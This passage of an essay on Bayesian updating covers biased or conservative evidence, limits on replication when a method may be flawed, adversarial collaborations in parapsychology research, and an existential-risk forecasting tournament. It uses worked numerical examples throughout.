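Some kinds of resistance slow a reader down without moving them the wrong way. A conservative reader like those in Hill's experiment, who responds 73% as much as they should on the log scale, treats a likelihood ratio of 1.2 as 1.14 and needs 35 items instead of 26 to reach the same conclusion. General doubt about whether sources are reliable also weakens evidence without reversing it. A reader moves the wrong way only if they shift each item in a fixed direction, for example because they want a particular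 answer to be true or because they have used their prior to reinterpret the item. Overreaction to weak signals would speed the reader up, but it would exaggerate weak evidence on both sides.

Real evidence is also mixed, so the task takes longer. Suppose each study comes out for or against a claim, and a favourable result has a probability of 6/11 if the claim is true and 5/11 if it is false. A favourable study then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and an unfavourable one has a ratio of 1/1.2. Even if the claim is true, favourable results will outnumber unfavourable ones by an average of only one in every 11 studies, so the reader needs nearly 300 studies to gain a lead of 26. If each study were right three times in four, about ten would be enough to shift the odds as much.

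People usually discover this kind of bias through feedback. A weather forecaster who always discounts signs of rain will soon see that it rains more often than predicted. But a person who discounts evidence about whether the death penalty deters murder may never discover the bias, because no later event reveals the answer. Unlike with a trapped prior, the reader may interpret each piece of evidence almost correctly and still end up far from the truth.

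### When a claim can shift the blame

A claim usually predicts a result only when combined with other assumptions. Suppose a study finds no sign that the death penalty deters murder. Someone who believes it does can reply that executions were too rare for the study to detect an effect. This may be a good reply, and Bayes' rule shows how much it weakens the study as evidence against deterrence.

Say the believer is 80% sure of deterrence and 60% sure that the study could have detected it. A study that could detect a real effect has a 10% chance of missing it. In every other case, the chance of finding nothing is 90%. The probability of finding nothing if deterrence is real is therefore

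0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42

compared with 0.9 if it isn't, a ratio of 0.47. The believer's confidence in deterrence should fall from 80% to 65%, and their confidence that the study could have detected an effect should fall from 60% to 30%. The claim and the assumption share the blame.

A believer who is 80% confident in an effect makes a mistake by blaming a null result entirely on the assumption that the study could detect it. If they decide after seeing the result that the study could never have worked, they will stay at 80%. But if they would have accepted the same study as sound had it found an effect, no result could have counted against their view.

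### Why more of the same evidence stops helping

Disputed methods set a limit of a different kind. Suppose that a certain type of study always finds an effect when the effect is real. If the effect isn't real, there is a 0.2 probability that the method has a flaw that produces the same result every time. Otherwise, each study has a 5% chance of finding the effect by luck. The likelihood ratio after n positive studies is

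1 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05ⁿ)

This is 4.2 after one study, 4.95 after two and almost exactly 5 after three. It cannot exceed 1/0.2, or 5, however many times researchers repeat the study, just as a longer run of correct guesses could not settle Jaynes's telepathy case.

Different methods have different weaknesses. If two types of study each have a 0.2 probability of a flaw that would mimic the effect, and the flaws are unrelated, the probability that both methods have such a flaw is 0.04. This raises the upper limit on the likelihood ratio from 5 for one method to 25 for both.

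| Evidence, all of it positive | Highest likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One method, any number of studies | 5 | 5% |
| Two methods with unrelated flaws | 25 | 20% |
| Three methods with unrelated flaws | 125 | 56% |

Two or three studies by each of three methods can therefore provide stronger evidence than a thousand studies by one. The benefit depends on the methods' flaws being unrelated. If a flaw in the first method made a flaw in the second 50% likely, the limit for the two together would be only 10. Two surveys with different questions may have this problem if both rely on self-reports.

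The limit also depends on how much a reader distrusts the method. Someone who puts the probability of a flaw at 0.5 can't give the studies a combined likelihood ratio above 2, while someone who puts it at 0.05 can go up to 20. These two readers will draw very different conclusions from the same studies. More studies of the same kind won't resolve their disagreement, but testing the method itself might, for example by applying it where everyone knows there is no effect.

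### Experiments that believers and sceptics run together

Research on extrasensory perception has most of these problems. Its claimed effects are small, and critics distrust its methods. Koehler found that both parapsychologists and sceptics rate reports more highly when the findings match their own views. Some researchers have responded by working with their opponents.

In the 1990s, the parapsychologist Marilyn Schlitz and the sceptical psychologist Richard Wiseman tested whether people can unconsciously detect someone staring at them. The starer watched the participant over closed-circuit television from another room while a machine recorded the electrical activity of the participant's skin. Schlitz and Wiseman each ran sessions in the same laboratory, with the same equipment and procedure. Skin activity differed significantly between periods with and without staring in Schlitz's sessions,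 but not in Wiseman's. A second joint study, in another laboratory, had the same result.

A believer could explain the results by saying that Schlitz had an ability that Wiseman lacked, or that she put participants in a more receptive mood. A sceptic could suspect luck or a small difference in how the two ran the sessions. Both explanations predict a difference between the experimenters, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the difference does little to favour either explanation. In a third study, published in 2006, Schlitz, Wiseman and their colleagues varied who greeted the participants and who did the staring, which could have helped to explain the difference. They found no significant effect for either experimenter.

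In 2011, the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that people could guess which of two curtains on a screen would hide an erotic picture before a computer had chosen the picture's position. They were right in 828 of 1,560 guesses, or 53.1%. That result is about 19 times as probable if the true success rate is 53.1% as it is if people are guessing by pure chance. Someone who had put the probability that such an ability exists at one in a million should have raised it to about 19 in a million, even if they were certain that the experiment had no flaws.

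In the Transparent Psi Project (Kekecs et al., 2023), a panel of believers and opponents agreed in advance on how to repeat this experiment. Several laboratories carried it out, the data went straight into a public archive, and outside auditors checked the work. Participants made nearly 38,000 guesses and were right 49.89% of the time.

How strongly this counts against the ability depends on how large its supporters say it is.

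| Claimed success rate | How many times more probable the result is under chance |
|---|---|
| 53.1% | About 10³³ |
| 51% | About 10,000 |
| 50.5% | About 15 |
| 50.2% | About 2 |

The experiment all but rules out an ability of the size Bem reported, at least under these conditions. It provides little evidence about an ability that adds one correct guess in 500. A supporter can always propose a smaller effect, but each reduction gives up part of the original claim, and an effect of 0.2 percentage points could not explain Bem's 53.1% without a lot of luck. Because the experiment was designed jointly, supporters who had approved the procedure could not easily say afterwards that it was unsuitable.

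### A tournament about the distant future

Joint design works when the two sides can agree on a test, but some claims concern events that may not happen for decades. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity from nuclear war, disease, artificial intelligence and other causes. Some were specialists in these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The organisers rewarded participants for good forecasts and for persuasive arguments.

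*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports large disagreements that hardly narrowed during the tournament. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side "materially moved the other's views" in four months of discussion.

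They consider this puzzling if the forecasters were careful Bayesians. Part of the reason is that a Bayesian treats another sensible person's opinion as evidence. In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesians who start from the same prior can't go on disagreeing once their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

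But the forecasters may not have started from the same prior, and the arguments may not have been new. A specialist who has heard the case for optimism ten times has already taken it into account, so hearing it again has a likelihood ratio of one and should not change their estimate. Each side may also have had reason to discount the other's opinion. Superforecasters could doubt that people who choose to study a danger are typical, and specialists could doubt that skill in forecasting next year's events extends to the end of the century. The lack of movement is therefore compatible with Bayes' rule.

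Karger and colleagues prefer another explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do this more when no result will come soon enough to prove them wrong. As support, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and that this group also overestimated how worried others would be. The first finding is weak evidence, because someone who sincerely believes the danger is decades away would make the same forecasts. The second is somewhat harder to explain without this bias, because although people can reasonably use their own opinions to guess what others think, four months of discussion should have given them better evidence.

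The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* has since scored the forecasts on 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, and found that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The organisers' article *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk. A large difference in accuracy would have been some reason to trust one side more, but only if short-run skill carries over to the long run.

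Even events that bear on the disagreement may do little to settle it. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe this century a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. They agree that a certain warning sign has a 60% chance of appearing by 2030 if the catastrophe is coming and a 50% chance if it isn't. If the sign appears, their estimates rise to 11.8% and 1.2%. If it doesn't, their estimates fall to 8.2% and 0.8%. Either way, they still disagree by a factor of about ten. To narrow the gap, they would have to find events to which they assign different likelihoods, so that the outcomes show which forecaster is the better guide.

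### Stating likelihoods in advance

One remedy is to write down, before seeing the evidence, how probable each possible result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The probabilities under each hypothesis must add up to one, so if a positive study has a probability of 60% when the claim is true and 50% when it is false, a negative study has probabilities of 40% and 50%. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2 for the positive result and 0.8 for the negative one. A person who has written this down can't later say that the negative result means nothing.

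Two people can still disagree very widely about the numbers. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) gives the example of a researcher asking whether a country's elites deliberately helped an authoritarian leader into power or its institutions failed to stop him. Of the researcher's 12 pieces of evidence, nine point to the elites, including a secret memo about the plan, and three point to the institutions.

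Someone who gives ordinary items a ratio of 5 and the memo a ratio of 50 gets a combined ratio of 5⁸ × 50 / 5³, or 156,250, in favour of the elites. A colleague who gives ordinary items 1.5 and the memo 2 gets about 15. Starting from even odds, the first person is more than 99.999% sure and the colleague is 94% sure, although they agree about which side every item favours. They can find out where they disagree by stating their ratios, but this doesn't settle who is right.

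Stating a belief before looking at the data is easier than putting a number on a likelihood, which most people have never done. In *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023), people who stated their beliefs before seeing charts were about 21% better at working out the true relationship than a control group, and made about 12% fewer false discoveries. Stating beliefs was no more helpful for misleading charts than for accurate ones, so it may work by making people pay closer attention to the data in general. Some participants also seemed to anchor on their stated beliefs and disregard strong evidence.

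### Blind analysis and joint design

Researchers can also keep their beliefs from influencing their choices in an analysis. In a blind analysis, someone first alters the data, for example by shuffling the values of an important variable. The analyst decides which cases to exclude and which statistical model to use, and only then sees the real data. About half the teams in the project on religion and well-being worked this way, while the others wrote a plan without seeing any data. The advantage of blinding is that the analyst can notice odd features of the data and allow for them.

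Suppose that a sound analysis has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist. A positive result is then 16 times as likely if the effect is real as if it isn't. If the researcher instead tries ten independent analyses and reports whichever comes out positive, the chance of finding a nonexistent effect rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Even if a real effect were certain to be detected, the ratio would then be only 1/0.4, or 2.5. Ten analyses of the same data are not independent, so the chance of a false positive usually rises less than this. But a reader who sees only the published result can't tell how many analyses the researcher tried.

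Blinding the analyst doesn't correct errors already in the data. If a method has a 0.2 probability of misleading, with 0.12 coming from the analyst's choices and 0.08 from the way people answered the questions, blinding removes only the 0.12. This raises the limit on the likelihood ratio from 5 to 12.5. Raising it further requires better measurements or a different method.

Joint design can reduce both parts, because opponents are strongly motivated to look for flaws and can insist on fixing them before the study begins. It also makes people commit to what they will accept as evidence. But it takes time and requires each side to trust that the other is serious, and people who weren't involved can still reject the result. The tournament also brought opponents together, but they exchanged arguments about existing evidence instead of producing new evidence, which may be why so little changed.

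### How one-sided would a search have to be?

All these remedies apply before the evidence is collected. Often the evidence already exists, and someone who believed the conclusion may have collected it. López and colleagues offer a way to assess how one-sided the collection would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

Their method counts the items of evidence on each side instead of weighing each item's strength, which is disputed. Let θ be the share of all existing evidence, found or not, that points to the elites. This share should be more than a half if the elites were responsible, and a half or less if the institutions were. The method then calculates the probability, under each hypothesis, that nine of the 12 items found would point to the elites.

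The answer depends on which values of θ each hypothesis allows, so López and colleagues calculate two ratios. The first averages over all the values each hypothesis allows and is 20.7 in favour of the elites. The second uses the rival hypothesis's best-fitting value, exactly a half, and is 2.7. They accept the conclusion if the first ratio is at least 20 and the second is above 1.

To allow for a biased search, suppose the researcher was ω times as likely to find an item pointing to the elites as one pointing to the institutions. The probability that any item found points to the elites is then no longer θ but

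ωθ / (ωθ + 1 − θ)

If the evidence is in fact evenly split, but a search is three times as likely to find evidence against the elites as other evidence (ω = 3), we would expect 75% of the items found to be against them, or nine out of 12. López and colleagues increase ω until the conclusion fails one of their two tests. In the example, it fails when ω reaches 1.01, meaning the search is only 1% more likely to find evidence against the elites. If the memo counts as ten ordinary items, it fails when ω reaches 2.33.

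The figure of 1.01 looks alarming mainly because the first ratio, 20.7, was barely above the threshold of 20. Under the second test alone, ω would have to reach about 1.5 before an evenly split pool explained the counts as well as the elite hypothesis does. It therefore matters how the ratios fall as ω rises, as well as where they cross the threshold.

The method doesn't reveal how biased a search was, and it relies on the items being independent and fairly classified. It is useful because it turns a general accusation of bias into questions people can investigate. They can ask which archives the researcher visited, who refused an interview, and whether these gaps could plausibly have made one kind of evidence twice as easy to find. Similarly, someone who has followed a dispute for years through sympathetic newspapers, and remembers nine reports that supported their view and three that didn't,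 can ask whether a supporting report was three times as likely to reach them.
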